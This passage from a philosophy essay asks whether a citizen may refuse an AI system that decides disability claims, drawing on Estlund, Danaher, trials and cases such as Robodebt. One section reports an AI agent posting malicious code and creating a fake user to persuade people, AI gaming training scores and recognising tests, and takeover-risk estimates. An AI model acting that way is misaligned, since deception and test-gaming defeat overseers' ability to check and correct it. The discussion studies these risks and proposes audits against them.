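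The duty might also keep growing. If a 6% error rate made it wrong to refuse this system, a 5% error rate might make it wrong to refuse next year's, and Mara would have to accept whichever system a supplier had most recently improved. Estlund's requirement that an authority be the best available, or nearly the best, gives some protection, since a system with a 6% error rate is probably close enough to one with 5%. The caseworkers' method may no longer be nearly the best, but that would mean only that people are free to refuse the caseworkers' authority. The agency would still need a reason why people must accept the replacement.

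So a large improvement can create a duty to support some change, but it creates a duty to accept this particular change only if the alternatives are much worse.

### The evidence from breast screening

The agency also has to show that the system is better. The best evidence that AI can improve a public service comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of breast screening among about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of cancers, while two radiologists working without it found 73.8%. Screening with AI therefore missed about a quarter fewer cancers, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were also 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference could be due to chance. In interim results, AI reduced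 the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Because women were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening, differences between the women are unlikely to explain the difference in detection. Someone who still insisted that AI couldn't help find cancers would be hard to take seriously. The trial therefore shows that evidence can make a claim like the agency's very difficult to deny.

However, the trial tested radiologists working with AI, whereas the agency's 6% error rate is for a system that decides by itself. A cancer diagnosis is also easier to check than a decision about disability. A biopsy, or a tumour that appears a year later, can show that a radiologist was wrong. Whether someone is too ill to work depends partly on how much pain we think people should have to work through, and no later event will settle that. If the agency counts a decision as wrong when a panel of its experts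 disagrees with it, a 6% error rate means the system agrees with the panel 94% of the time. Someone who thinks the panel is too strict could accept this figure and still deny that the system decides well.

The hospital also shares the patient's goal of finding any cancer early. The agency has to pay for each claim it grants, so it has a financial reason to prefer a strict system.

The agency could run its own trial by randomly assigning 10,000 claims to either caseworkers or the system, then asking independent assessors to decide them again without knowing which had made the original decision. This would be strong evidence of how well the system applies simple rules, such as whether a claimant earns too much to qualify, but weaker evidence of how well it assesses pain. Even a perfect result would establish only that the system is good at its job, not that refusing to use it would be wrong,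 just as an accurate screening result doesn't place a woman under a duty to have surgery.

### Does the system need people to accept it?

The weakest premise is that the system needs general acceptance. Prejuria's juries would achieve little if people kept beating defendants they had acquitted, but the benefits system could decide 100,000 claims well even if half the public denied that it had any authority.

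A claimant can treat an automated decision as binding until someone overturns it and still think that automating it was a mistake. The agency might object that people who don't accept the system will appeal every decision, and caseworkers will end up rereading the claims. But a claimant who appeals is using a right the agency itself gives her.

Some automated systems do depend on acceptance. Suppose an AI system evacuates a city before a flood by telling each street when to leave and which road to take. If people on the safer streets set off early, they will block the road for those in danger. The system works only if people follow its instructions even when they think those instructions are mistaken. Human planners would struggle to replace it because they couldn't keep track of traffic on hundreds of streets at once. A resident who refused its authority would be in much the same position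 as Joe.

The argument is therefore much stronger for systems that coordinate what many people do than for systems that assess people one at a time, like the one in Mara's case.

### How much would it cost Mara?

Most people would lose very little by accepting the system. If Mara never claims benefits, she may not notice the change. If she does claim, her chance of getting a wrong decision halves on average, so she is better off.

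But here too, a low average error rate can leave people with a rare illness much worse off. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 claimants have the same rare illness. The caseworkers get 12% of these claims wrong, or 240 a year, and the system gets 30% wrong, or 600. The system's overall error rate could still be 6% if it got 5,400 of the other 98,000 claims wrong. A claimant with this illness would be two and a half times as likely to get a wrong decision as before, and it is hard to believe that she would be wrong to refuse.

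The agency could answer her by leaving these 2,000 claims with the caseworkers. Total mistakes would then fall from 6,000 to 5,640, so everyone should welcome this. But the agency can do it only if it has looked for groups like hers and kept enough caseworkers to handle their claims.

Some claimants would also miss being able to explain their condition to a person who decides the claim. This is a real loss, but most people would probably accept it if 4,000 more disabled people got the money they were owed.

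### Who would hold the authority?

The agency's argument treats the AI system itself as the authority, which creates a problem if the supplier replaces the model. If Mara had a duty to consent to the old model's authority, we would have to ask whether she now has a duty to consent to the new one's. This problem doesn't arise if the agency holds the authority, because it remains the same agency when it changes its software, just as it does when a caseworker retires. Mara also needs someone who can answer for a wrong order and correct it.

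Albania has come closest to naming software as the holder of public power. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI avatar, as a member of the cabinet. The Express Tribune's *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all government contracts with private companies. Diella began as a chatbot on the government's website. Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026) reports that Albania's National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

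DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. The president's decree appointing the cabinet didn't list Diella among the ministers and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Any authority that came with the post therefore belonged to Rama.

Diella still doesn't award contracts. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, found in February that it was still a chatbot. In November 2026 the government presented a new system of centralised purchasing. Albania's public broadcaster continued to call Diella a minister (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). But according to the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology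 will support each stage while humans keep making the decisions.

Work on the new software was only about to start. Rama said Diella would collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers and oversee how officials write specifications and evaluate bids. If officials simply approve the software's evaluations, this would be AI delegation in practice.

Diella has also led to a dispute about actual consent. The actor Anila Bisha signed a contract in December 2024 that let the government use her face and voice for the website's chatbot for a year. Bisha says nobody told her that the same avatar would become a minister, and is asking for €1 million in damages. The government says the claim has no basis. Whatever the court decides, someone might understandably agree to be the face of a chatbot but not of a minister. Similarly, accepting an AI system that answers questions about benefits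 doesn't mean accepting one that decides who gets them.

### Consent to the AI or consent to democracy

If the agency holds the authority, there are two ways to argue that Mara must comply. The direct argument is the six-step one above, in which the system's own merits make it wrong to refuse. The democratic argument starts from Estlund's claim that it would be wrong to refuse the authority of a competent democracy. If that democracy's parliament votes to let an AI system decide claims, people have a duty to comply with the orders the agency issues under the new law.

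The democratic route is stronger because it allows for parliament being wrong. The direct route requires the agency to show that the system is clearly better, and someone with reasonable doubts may be free to refuse it. Under the democratic route, Mara may have a duty to comply even if she correctly believes that the caseworkers did a better job, just as she may have to pay a tax that she correctly believes is unwise.

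It also avoids two of the difficulties above. The agency could reduce its mistakes by buying the AI system or by paying for a second caseworker, and choosing between such options is part of a parliament's job. Because Mara's duty comes from the law, it doesn't lapse when the supplier replaces the model.

She can still campaign against the system, vote for a party that promises to scrap it, and tell everyone that parliament made a mistake. On this route she has to obey the agency's orders but doesn't have to approve of how the agency makes them.

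The democratic route depends on Estlund's whole argument about democracy, including the doubtful claim that wrongful refusals are null. It also covers only what the democracy has actually decided. In Albania, parliament approved the new government's programme with 82 votes out of 140 seats while the opposition boycotted the vote, as Fortune (2025) reported. Approving a whole programme isn't the same as passing a law that puts an AI system in charge of public contracts. The session was also 25 minutes of shouting, which is a poor example of the discussion that is supposed to make democratic decisions better than random ones.

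An agency that buys a system without a vote has an even weaker claim, because an older law that lets it choose its own tools may not cover the policy choices built into the software.

Estlund also holds that a democracy's authority doesn't extend to laws that undermine democracy itself. Automating disability claims doesn't seem to undermine democracy, but a law that let an AI system decide who may vote clearly would.

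Estlund's limit is harder to apply to many small changes. Suppose parliament automates benefits one year, then taxes, then planning permission, until its members can no longer find out how the state makes most of its decisions. Each law might look harmless, but together they would leave voters with little control. The limit gives us a reason to worry about this, but we can't use it to identify which law went too far.

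### Why being right doesn't make the AI boss

As AI systems improve, governments may be tempted to skip the vote and rely on accuracy alone. Part of Estlund's case for democracy might seem to support this. Estlund asks why, if only fairness matters, we don't settle political questions by flipping a coin. A coin flip gives everyone equal influence over the result, since nobody has any, and it costs much less than an election. The idea seems absurd because we also want good decisions. But if quality matters, one might ask why the most accurate decision-maker shouldn't decide.

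Estlund answers much as he did about compulsory Bible study, where a non-Christian's objection counts even if Christianity is true. Likewise, even if the AI system did make half as many mistakes as the caseworkers, that wouldn't give it authority over people who reasonably doubted it.

The comparison with religion makes Mara's position look stronger than it is, because randomised trials can test whether the system makes fewer mistakes but not which religion is true. If several good trials showed that the system made fewer mistakes, doubting this would become less reasonable. But trials can't show how ill someone should have to be before the state supports them, and on that question Mara's disagreement with the system's designers is more like a religious one.

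Danaher applies Estlund's framework to algorithms. He starts with the case for epistocracy, which is that public decisions can be better or worse, some people are better at finding the good ones, and so decisions would seem more legitimate if those people had the power to make them. Estlund had in mind a fixed group of generally wiser people, but Danaher uses "epistocracy" for any case where we favour certain decision-makers because they know better, even about one narrow subject. By that definition, the benefits agency would be proposing a small epistocracy.

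He calls a system "algocratic" if algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in it. His argument against such systems has two premises:

1. Legitimate ways of making public decisions must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.

Danaher concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy. He illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to any free space on the shelves. The workers know this saves room and time, but they can't find anything unless the software gives them a route. Danaher fears that citizens could similarly know what the state's software is for without being able to follow what it does.

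Danaher doesn't think human review would solve the problem. Reviewers can't check reasoning that nobody can interpret, and where experts can interpret it, everyone else has to rely on the experts, which brings back epistocracy. He also considers giving each person an AI assistant to explain the other systems. He notes that in human-computer chess teams, strong players did worse when they kept second-guessing the computer. People might likewise learn to defer to their assistants.

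This last objection isn't very persuasive in Mara's case. She needs to know whether the benefits system left out her hospital letter, which doesn't require her to do the system's task better than it does. An assistant that pointed out the omission would help her even if she couldn't follow everything else.

Danaher's argument is about legitimacy, so in Estlund's terms it bears mainly on whether the agency may enforce its decisions. It affects Mara's duty to obey only if the system's opacity makes it permissible for her to refuse. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. For example, a claimant who can't find out why the agency rejected her can't prepare a proper appeal. This view seems right, because people don't complain that they can't follow how a post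 office's software sorts letters.

The reply also argues that algorithms don't seem to have the duties of human officials, so the usual standards of legitimacy may not apply to them. But if the agency holds the authority, it has those duties, such as the duty to give reasons, whichever tool it uses.

### Would normative consent favour the best procedure?

Hall argues that Estlund's theory can't rule out epistocracy. Even if normative consent worked, it would bind people to whichever procedure best solved the urgent problem, which might not be democracy. The agency could use the same reasoning. If people have a duty to accept the juries because the juries prevent suffering, they should have a duty to accept an AI system that prevents more of it.

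Estlund answers that experts aren't available as rulers if someone could reasonably doubt their wisdom. Hall thinks we could avoid this problem by excluding clearly ignorant voters instead of identifying the wisest ones, because no reasonable person could deny that the excluded voters are ignorant. He is trying to show that Estlund can't use normative consent to defend democracy in particular. He doesn't conclude that epistocracy has authority, since he thinks normative consent fails anyway.

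People may agree that some voters are ignorant, but they could still reasonably object to whoever writes the test for excluding those voters. Estlund's point about literacy tests seems to apply here.

Hall's idea is more promising for software. The agency could stop claiming that the system judges disability better than caseworkers do, and use the system only to catch clear mistakes. If a caseworker adds up a claimant's income wrongly or applies a rule that parliament has repealed, the system could send the claim back. It is hard to imagine a reasonable objection to this, and anyone can check the sum afterwards. If a third of the caseworkers' 12,000 mistakes are of this kind, the system would prevent up to 4,000 wrong decisions a year without taking over any difficult judgements. That is fewer than the 6,000 that full automation would prevent, but the agency would have a much better answer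 to people like Mara.

Hall also argues that real democracies do no better than a coin flip at choosing the right policies, because citizens with different values accept only reasons that fit what they already believe. If he is right, a democracy has no authority under Estlund's theory, so voting for automation can't give the agency any. Hall seems too pessimistic about questions where people share a goal. Voters who disagree about religion can still recognise evidence that a benefits office is losing people's letters.

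### Is the AI more like the juries or the church fathers?

Donahue's defence of AI against the usual objections to epistocracy has some force here. Unlike the church fathers, an AI system doesn't belong to a church or a social class, and it won't meet with friends to decide what should happen to Prudence Powers.

But the people who build the system and choose its settings aren't like a jury either, because they may work for one company for years rather than serve for a single trial. They choose which past decisions to train it on, and if the caseworkers made those decisions, 12% of them may be wrong. They also help decide how strong a claim has to be before the system accepts it.

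Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that computer systems concentrate power in this way. The head of the company behind the COMPAS risk scores could influence bail decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Previously, no individual could do this without going through legislatures or courts. The benefits agency's system also concentrates power, on a smaller scale. If 500 caseworkers share the 100,000 claims equally, an unusually harsh caseworker can affect 200 people a year, whereas an engineer who makes the system slightly stricter could turn away 2,000.

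Albania's experience shows that it can be reasonable to distrust the people behind a system. Rama promised that Diella would make public contracts incorruptible. In December 2025 a special court placed senior officials of the agency that runs Diella under restrictions that included house arrest, during an investigation into alleged corruption in public contracts. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the agency was facing an investigation into an alleged bid-rigging scheme. These are allegations, and they don't show that anyone tampered with Diella. But an Albanian builder could still reasonably refuse to let this agency's software judge bids.

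Software has an advantage over juries and priests because we can test it repeatedly. The agency could submit the same claim 1,000 times with different names, ages and addresses, and see whether the decision changes. Such tests would answer many suspicions about the system, though not Estlund's worry about biases that nobody has thought to look for.

The agency could also make the system more like a jury by changing who controls it. For example, a randomly chosen group of citizens could decide how to balance wrongful rejections against wrongful payments, and the agency could publish their decision and require the supplier to follow it. The designers would still know more than anyone else about how the system works, but they would no longer choose its aims.

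Lazar's account of explanation helps show what else the agency owes people like Mara. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Someone who governs with this power needs more than good aims. Under what Lazar calls the publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether those in power are governing them legitimately and with proper authority. By "authority" he means roughly that the right people hold the power, whereas Estlund uses the word for the moral power to create duties.

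Because the agency owes this explanation to the whole community, Mara may ask for it even if she never claims benefits. She doesn't need to understand every calculation. Lazar points out that what counts as a good explanation depends on what the listener wants to do with it. If you want to build the same Lego model as a friend, your friend should tell you how the pieces fit together. Mara wants to check whether the agency is using its power properly, so the agency should tell her who chose the system's aims, how independent assessors tested it, and who can change its settings.

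This is more than an error rate but less than Danaher asks for, since he thinks people must be able to examine the factors behind the decisions. If the agency can't say who decided how strict the system should be, Mara has a good reason to refuse its authority on the direct route, even if the system makes half as many mistakes as the caseworkers. On the democratic route, she could argue that parliament never made the decision the agency is asking her to obey.

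## Do doubts about AI's reliability make refusal reasonable?

Mara refused because she doubts that the system will keep performing as well as the agency says. The fact that AI makes mistakes is not enough to make her refusal permissible. An authority can make some mistakes and still have authority, and Estlund suggests that a state's fallibility may not excuse refusing it as long as the state makes a "proper and competent effort at fairness". The caseworkers also make twice as many mistakes as the system.

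But the 6% error rate is an average, and Mara could reasonably worry that the mistakes fall mostly on a few people, or that one fault might spoil thousands of decisions at once. People outside the agency might also have no way to check the figure, and the system might have learned to pursue something other than what the agency wanted.

### Mistakes that fall on a few people

Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 claims involve rare conditions. The caseworkers get 12% wrong whatever the condition, so they make 1,200 wrong decisions about rare conditions and 10,800 about the rest. The system gets 24% of the rare-condition claims wrong, or 2,400, and 4% of the others, or 3,600. That adds up to 6,000 mistakes, as the agency promised, but people with rare conditions are twice as likely to get a wrong decision from the system as from a caseworker.

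Estlund would let some mistakes count for more than others. The AI system makes 1,200 more mistakes about rare conditions than the caseworkers and 7,200 fewer about the rest. A mistake about a rare condition would therefore have to count more than six times as much as any other mistake for the caseworkers to do better overall. Such a high weight is hard to defend, since someone with a common condition needs the money just as badly.

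A claimant who already knows she has a rare condition can still object that her own risk is higher. Someone who doesn't know whether she will ever be ill, or with what, can't make this objection on her own behalf, because her chance of a wrong decision falls from 12% to 6%.

If Mara is in that position, she could object on behalf of the others. Here too, there would be fewer mistakes overall, 4,800, if caseworkers kept the rare-condition claims. If the agency knows this and does nothing, it is hardly making a proper effort to be fair, and Mara has a good reason to refuse.

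Public bodies have burdened particular groups in this way before. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as cheats, and often demanded a whole year's allowance back over a small error such as a missing signature. From 2013, it helped choose which applications officials would check by using a risk model that counted non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

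The Dutch model was older and simpler than today's language models, and officials rather than the model demanded the money. We can therefore learn little from the case about how often a new system would make mistakes, but it makes it reasonable to ask whose claims the mistakes affect.

### One fault and 40,000 wrong decisions

Now suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of a fault that raises the system's wrong decisions from 6,000 to 40,000. The expected number of mistakes a year is then:

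0.95 × 6,000 + 0.05 × 40,000 = 7,700

This is still well below the caseworkers' 12,000. The system would do worse on average only if the fault occurred more often than about one year in six. But a bad year would be more than three times as bad as a normal year with caseworkers, and there is a 40% chance of at least one bad year in a ten-year period.

Mistakes may do more harm when they come all at once, so the average number of mistakes may not be all that matters. Suppose everyone who gets a wrong decision appeals, and the agency's appeals staff can correct 12,000 mistakes a year. They can correct every mistake the caseworkers make, and every mistake the AI system makes in a normal year, but a bad year with the AI system leaves 28,000 people with the wrong decision. That averages 1,400 people a year, compared with none under the caseworkers. Mara could accept all of the agency's figures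 and still reasonably prefer the caseworkers.

The system is vulnerable to bad years because its mistakes aren't independent. Estlund explains independence when he discusses the jury theorem. According to this theorem, if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong about a yes-or-no question, a large enough group will almost certainly get the right answer by majority vote. But this requires that one voter is no more likely to be right when another is right. Two people who make up their own minds can still fail this test if they think alike.

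If the caseworkers' mistakes were independent, a second caseworker would repeat only 12% of the first one's mistakes. A second run of the same program might repeat nearly all of the first run's mistakes. Real caseworkers are in between, because they share the same training and manual.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of a shared fault. Between 2015 and 2019, a program compared the income people reported each fortnight while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the program could spread the annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights.

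Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The program would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at $1,000 a fortnight, and calculate that she owed money. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

However, the program did what officials had designed it to do. They mistakenly treated average income as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, and clerks with the same instructions would have made the same mistake. So Mara should allow for shared faults among the caseworkers too. If there is a 1% chance each year that a bad instruction leads them to make 40,000 wrong decisions instead of 12,000, their expected total rises to 12,280.

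Automation makes a bad instruction more dangerous because it carries the instruction out faster and involves fewer people who might object. Before Robodebt, staff investigated roughly 20,000 mismatches a year themselves, often by contacting employers. The automated scheme reached about 20,000 a week. A caseworker who had to phone an employer about each debt would have had many chances to notice that the debts were wrong.

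### Performance that outsiders can't check

The agency can measure the system's usual error rate fairly quickly. If independent assessors check 10,000 randomly chosen decisions and find 6% wrong, the true rate is probably within half a percentage point of that. The risk of a rare fault is much harder to measure. A system with a 5% chance of a fault each year has a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one. The agency would need 59 years without a fault to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 5%, and the supplier would have replaced the model many times by then.

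The agency also cannot rely on how well some other AI product performs. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections. The test, for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, found that 14% of the chatbots' October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

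Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers. Answering questions from the public is a different task from reading a claimant's file, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often the benefits system would be wrong. But if people can disagree about a test of simple facts about voting, Mara has good reason to want details of how the agency tested decisions about disability.

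Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits is closer to her case. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) describes a tool, built on a Google service, that reads hearing transcripts and other evidence and recommends a ruling. A human referee then signs the recommendation or changes it. The state hopes to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

Pasquale reports experts' concern that a court might be unable to correct some mistakes a hurried referee missed, because it can't substitute its judgment for the referee's. He also worries that AI can supply plausible reasons for whatever it recommends. Staff of two American federal judges used AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotes to defendants. We can't tell from these examples how often such mistakes happen, but they show that a signature doesn't prove anyone checked the order.

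Even outsiders who can see everything may disagree about whether a system performed well. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy didn't, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Whether someone thinks the model did better than the judges may depend on whether they want judges to apply the law strictly or show mercy.

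Mara can leave that disagreement unsettled, but she needs access to the evidence. If the agency won't let anyone else test the system, she can reasonably refuse to rely on the 6% figure, even if it is correct.

### Systems that learn the wrong goal

An AI system might also do well in tests because it has learned to please its testers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports on lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. They argued that this training rewards a system for high scores, which isn't the same as making it want to help people.

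Suppose the agency trains its system to agree with a panel of experts, and the panel tends to believe claimants who write well. The system could learn to judge claims by how well they are written instead of by evidence of disability. It would agree with the panel most of the time and still reject claims from people who struggle to describe their illness.

Christiano gave a more dramatic example from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. As Field describes it, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When people got in its way, it created a second agent that posed as a user and tried to persuade them that the request was reasonable. A program that only sorts disability claims has far less opportunity to behave this way than an agent that can act on the internet. The agency would increase the risk if it let the system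 send emails, make payments and change its own records.

Tests may not reveal such behaviour. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. This is a problem for tests that submit the same claim 1,000 times with different names, because such a batch doesn't look like an ordinary day's work and the system might treat it differently.

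Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Stone and Mittelstadt mention Volkswagen as a company that the public trusted until its misconduct came out.

The agency could do the equivalent by letting the system decide real claims and then choosing some at random for independent assessors to decide again. The system couldn't behave well only on the checked claims, because they would be chosen after it had decided them. It might still behave differently in some unusual situation that the sample missed. But for a system that only decides claims, these checks would answer much of the worry about test results.

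### Wrong given the facts or wrong given the evidence?

Suppose the system makes half as many mistakes as the caseworkers, but the agency has published nothing to show it. Is Mara wrong to refuse? The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished several senses of "wrong" in *On What Matters* (2011), and two of them help here. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong if things were as the person's evidence suggests.

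A doctor might prescribe a drug that all the evidence suggests will cure a patient, but the drug kills him because of an allergy nobody could have known about. She acts wrongly in the fact-relative sense, but not in the evidence-relative sense.

We assume for now that the rest of the agency's argument succeeds, so refusing is wrong if the system works as promised. The table shows how the answer for Mara depends on which sense we use.

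| | Good public evidence that the system works | Poor public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system works as promised | Refusing is wrong in both senses | Refusing is wrong only given the facts |
| The system has a serious hidden fault | Refusing is wrong only given the evidence | Refusing is wrong in neither sense |

If only the facts mattered, Mara could be under the authority of a system she had no good reason to trust, and might not find out until years later. This seems unfair. The evidence-relative sense also fits Estlund's theory better, since he lets Prejurians refuse the church fathers over reasonable doubts, even if those doubts are mistaken.

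Whether Mara has a duty can then depend on what the agency tells her. If it publishes a good trial in June, refusing could be permissible in May and wrong in July. An engineer who has already seen the results might have a duty before Mara does. Mara can't avoid a duty by not reading the agency's two-page summary, because the relevant evidence should include whatever she could find with reasonable effort.

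But this seems to give the agency a reason to mislead her. Suppose it hides a serious fault and publishes trial results that look excellent. Given her evidence, she would be wrong to refuse, so the agency might seem to have gained authority over her by lying.

On Estlund's own account, a wrongful refusal leaves a person where valid consent would have left her, so it can't give her a duty that her consent wouldn't have created. Consent can be invalid if she is badly mistaken about what she is agreeing to, as when you lend your car to someone who turns out to have no driving licence. If Mara had consented to the system without knowing that it rejected claims more or less at random, her consent would probably have been invalid too, so her refusal probably doesn't create a duty either.

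The same reasoning might apply if the agency had made an honest mistake, since the borrower might not realise that her licence has expired. A small undiscovered problem wouldn't be enough. But the facts can matter in Mara's favour even when the evidence is against her. Her refusal is wrong only if the agency has good evidence and the system is roughly what that evidence suggests.

### When leading researchers disagree

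Mara might say it can't be unreasonable to distrust AI when some of the people who know most about it fear it. Hinton says we don't know how to keep superintelligent AI under control. Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% and wants AI companies to immediately stop working on better algorithms (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

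Christiano also thinks that no single current method has better than even odds of letting us control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He recently joined OpenAI's board, so it would be hard to dismiss him as an uninformed opponent of the industry, though he gave Patel these views as a private citizen.

Other researchers are less worried. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a tool that people can keep under control without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs.

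This disagreement helps Mara in one way. An outlook can be qualified without being true, and it would be strange to call a fear crazy when leading researchers share it after studying the subject for years. The agency therefore can't say that no reasonable person doubts that advanced AI is safe.

But her doubt also has to be about the thing she is refusing. If there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover next year, that chance is almost the same whether caseworkers or software decide disability claims at one agency, and a takeover would be a disaster for claimants either way. Fear of a takeover gives her a much better reason to refuse if the agency wants to let a powerful general-purpose model control payments, or if the whole government plans to depend on the same model.

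The researchers' narrower point, that training may teach a system to get high scores without teaching it the intended goal, is more relevant to her. She can accept it whatever she thinks about the chance of a takeover. If the agency's only evidence is a high score on its own test, this point gives her a reason to doubt that evidence.

Mara's reasonable doubt may free her from a duty to consent, but it doesn't give her a veto over the policy. Estlund says that when people reasonably disagree about whether educated voters share a hidden bias, we can't use either side's view to justify a political arrangement. Likewise, the agency can't justify its system by assuming that Christiano is too worried, and Mara can't insist that everyone keep the caseworkers by assuming that he is right.

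### Would the same doubts defeat democracy?

The agency could reply that if doubts like Mara's justify refusal, nobody has to obey a democracy either. Voters share prejudices, and a single bad decision by an elected government can harm millions of people. We can't directly observe how voters decide. Politicians may learn how to win elections instead of how to govern well, much as an AI system may learn how to get high scores.

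Estlund is vulnerable to this reply because he accepts that he has done little to defend the claim that democracies tend to make good decisions. He also lets people object to extra votes for the educated on the grounds that this group might have a bias nobody has identified. If Mara may refuse the AI system because it might have some unidentified fault, it isn't clear why an anarchist couldn't reject parliament's authority for the same reason.

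Estlund says that a view isn't qualified just because nobody can test it, since nobody can test crazy beliefs about ghosts and conspiracies either. The history of literacy tests makes the suspicion about educated voters more respectable. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal similarly make it more reasonable to suspect an automated benefits system. But officials designed Robodebt and made the demands in the Dutch scandal, so both cases also give us reason to suspect human administrators.

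Estlund defends democracy by arguing that equal voting, unlike giving some people extra votes, singles nobody out as wiser. Mara can't easily use this defence for the caseworkers, because they are appointed officials with power over claimants rather than a body of equal citizens, and Estlund isn't sure he would object to officials and judges having more power than other people.

So it seems fair to hold the caseworkers and the software to the same standard. It isn't enough for Mara to say that the software might make mistakes, because the caseworkers might too. Her doubt should count if she has some reason to think that the system is worse than the caseworkers in a way that matters, and the agency hasn't answered it. The worry about 28,000 uncorrected mistakes in a bad year meets this test.

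This standard is also easier for democracy to meet. Someone who objects that voters are biased has to name an available alternative that would do better, and a dictator or a council of experts would have biases too. But the standard is less strict than the one Estlund applies to extra votes for the educated. Anyone who thinks that choosing software over caseworkers is a form of rule by experts could therefore reject this standard, and Mara would then need much less evidence for her doubts.

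### What would make continued refusal unreasonable?

The agency should begin to answer Mara's doubts by publishing error rates for different groups, based on independent checks of real decisions. A random sample of 10,000 claims would include about 1,000 that involve rare conditions, which is enough to reveal an error rate of 24%. But a disease with 100 claimants a year would contribute about ten, which is too few. The agency would have to check all 100 claims or leave them with caseworkers.

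The system decides about 1,900 claims a week. To detect sudden faults, the agency could have caseworkers decide 100 of those claims again each week, chosen at random, without knowing what the system decided. Because caseworkers make mistakes too, they would normally disagree with the system about 17 of the 100. If a fault raised the system's error rate to 40%, they would disagree about 42. The agency could notice the problem in the first week, after about 770 wrong decisions instead of 40,000.

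These checks would address Mara's worry about a bad year better than a long record without faults would. They would require the agency to make 5,200 extra decisions a year, which is few compared with the 100,000 its caseworkers make now.

The checks wouldn't catch a mistake that the caseworkers shared, such as an unlawful instruction. Robodebt shows why the agency also needs to learn from appeals. From 2017, some members of the tribunal hearing Robodebt appeals ruled that averaging someone's income wasn't enough to prove a debt. The department didn't challenge these rulings but kept using the method. Because the rulings weren't public, most other people with similar debts never heard about them. If the benefits agency published such rulings and applied them to every similar claim, an unlawful rule would be much less likely to last for years.

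Mara could still say that the disaster hasn't happened yet. Estlund makes a related point about procedures that people defend as better in the long run. However much time has passed, someone can always say that the results so far are temporary. Mara could likewise keep waiting for the system to fail, whatever the evidence, without being illogical.

Evidence that the AI is reliable could make refusal unreasonable. Suppose outsiders have confirmed that no group does worse than before, the weekly checks have worked, and the agency has corrected the mistakes it found. Mara would then need a new reason to think the caseworkers were safer. If the agency asked what result would change her mind and she couldn't think of one, her objection would no longer be about reliability.

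## Do doubts about reversing the decision make refusal reasonable?

Mara also doubts that the agency could return to caseworkers after letting them go. Good test results don't remove this doubt, because a system that works now might fail in year six, or people might come to want something different from it. Delegation is reversible if the public can withdraw it in practice, which requires that the necessary people, skills, records and legal powers still exist. Legal power alone isn't enough, because if the agency has no caseworkers left, parliament can repeal the automation law but nobody will be there to read claims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from losing every realistic means of restoring it, and notes that formal authority could outlast both.

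### Can anyone validly consent to irrevocable rule?

According to Estlund, a null refusal leaves a person with the same duties she would have had if she had validly consented. It can therefore give her a duty only if valid consent was possible. Moderate consent theorists hold that consent to slavery is void however sincere it is. So normative consent can't make a slave of someone who refuses, since even agreeing wouldn't have bound her. If consent to irrevocable rule is void in the same way, normative consent can't bind Mara to such rule, however well the AI system works.

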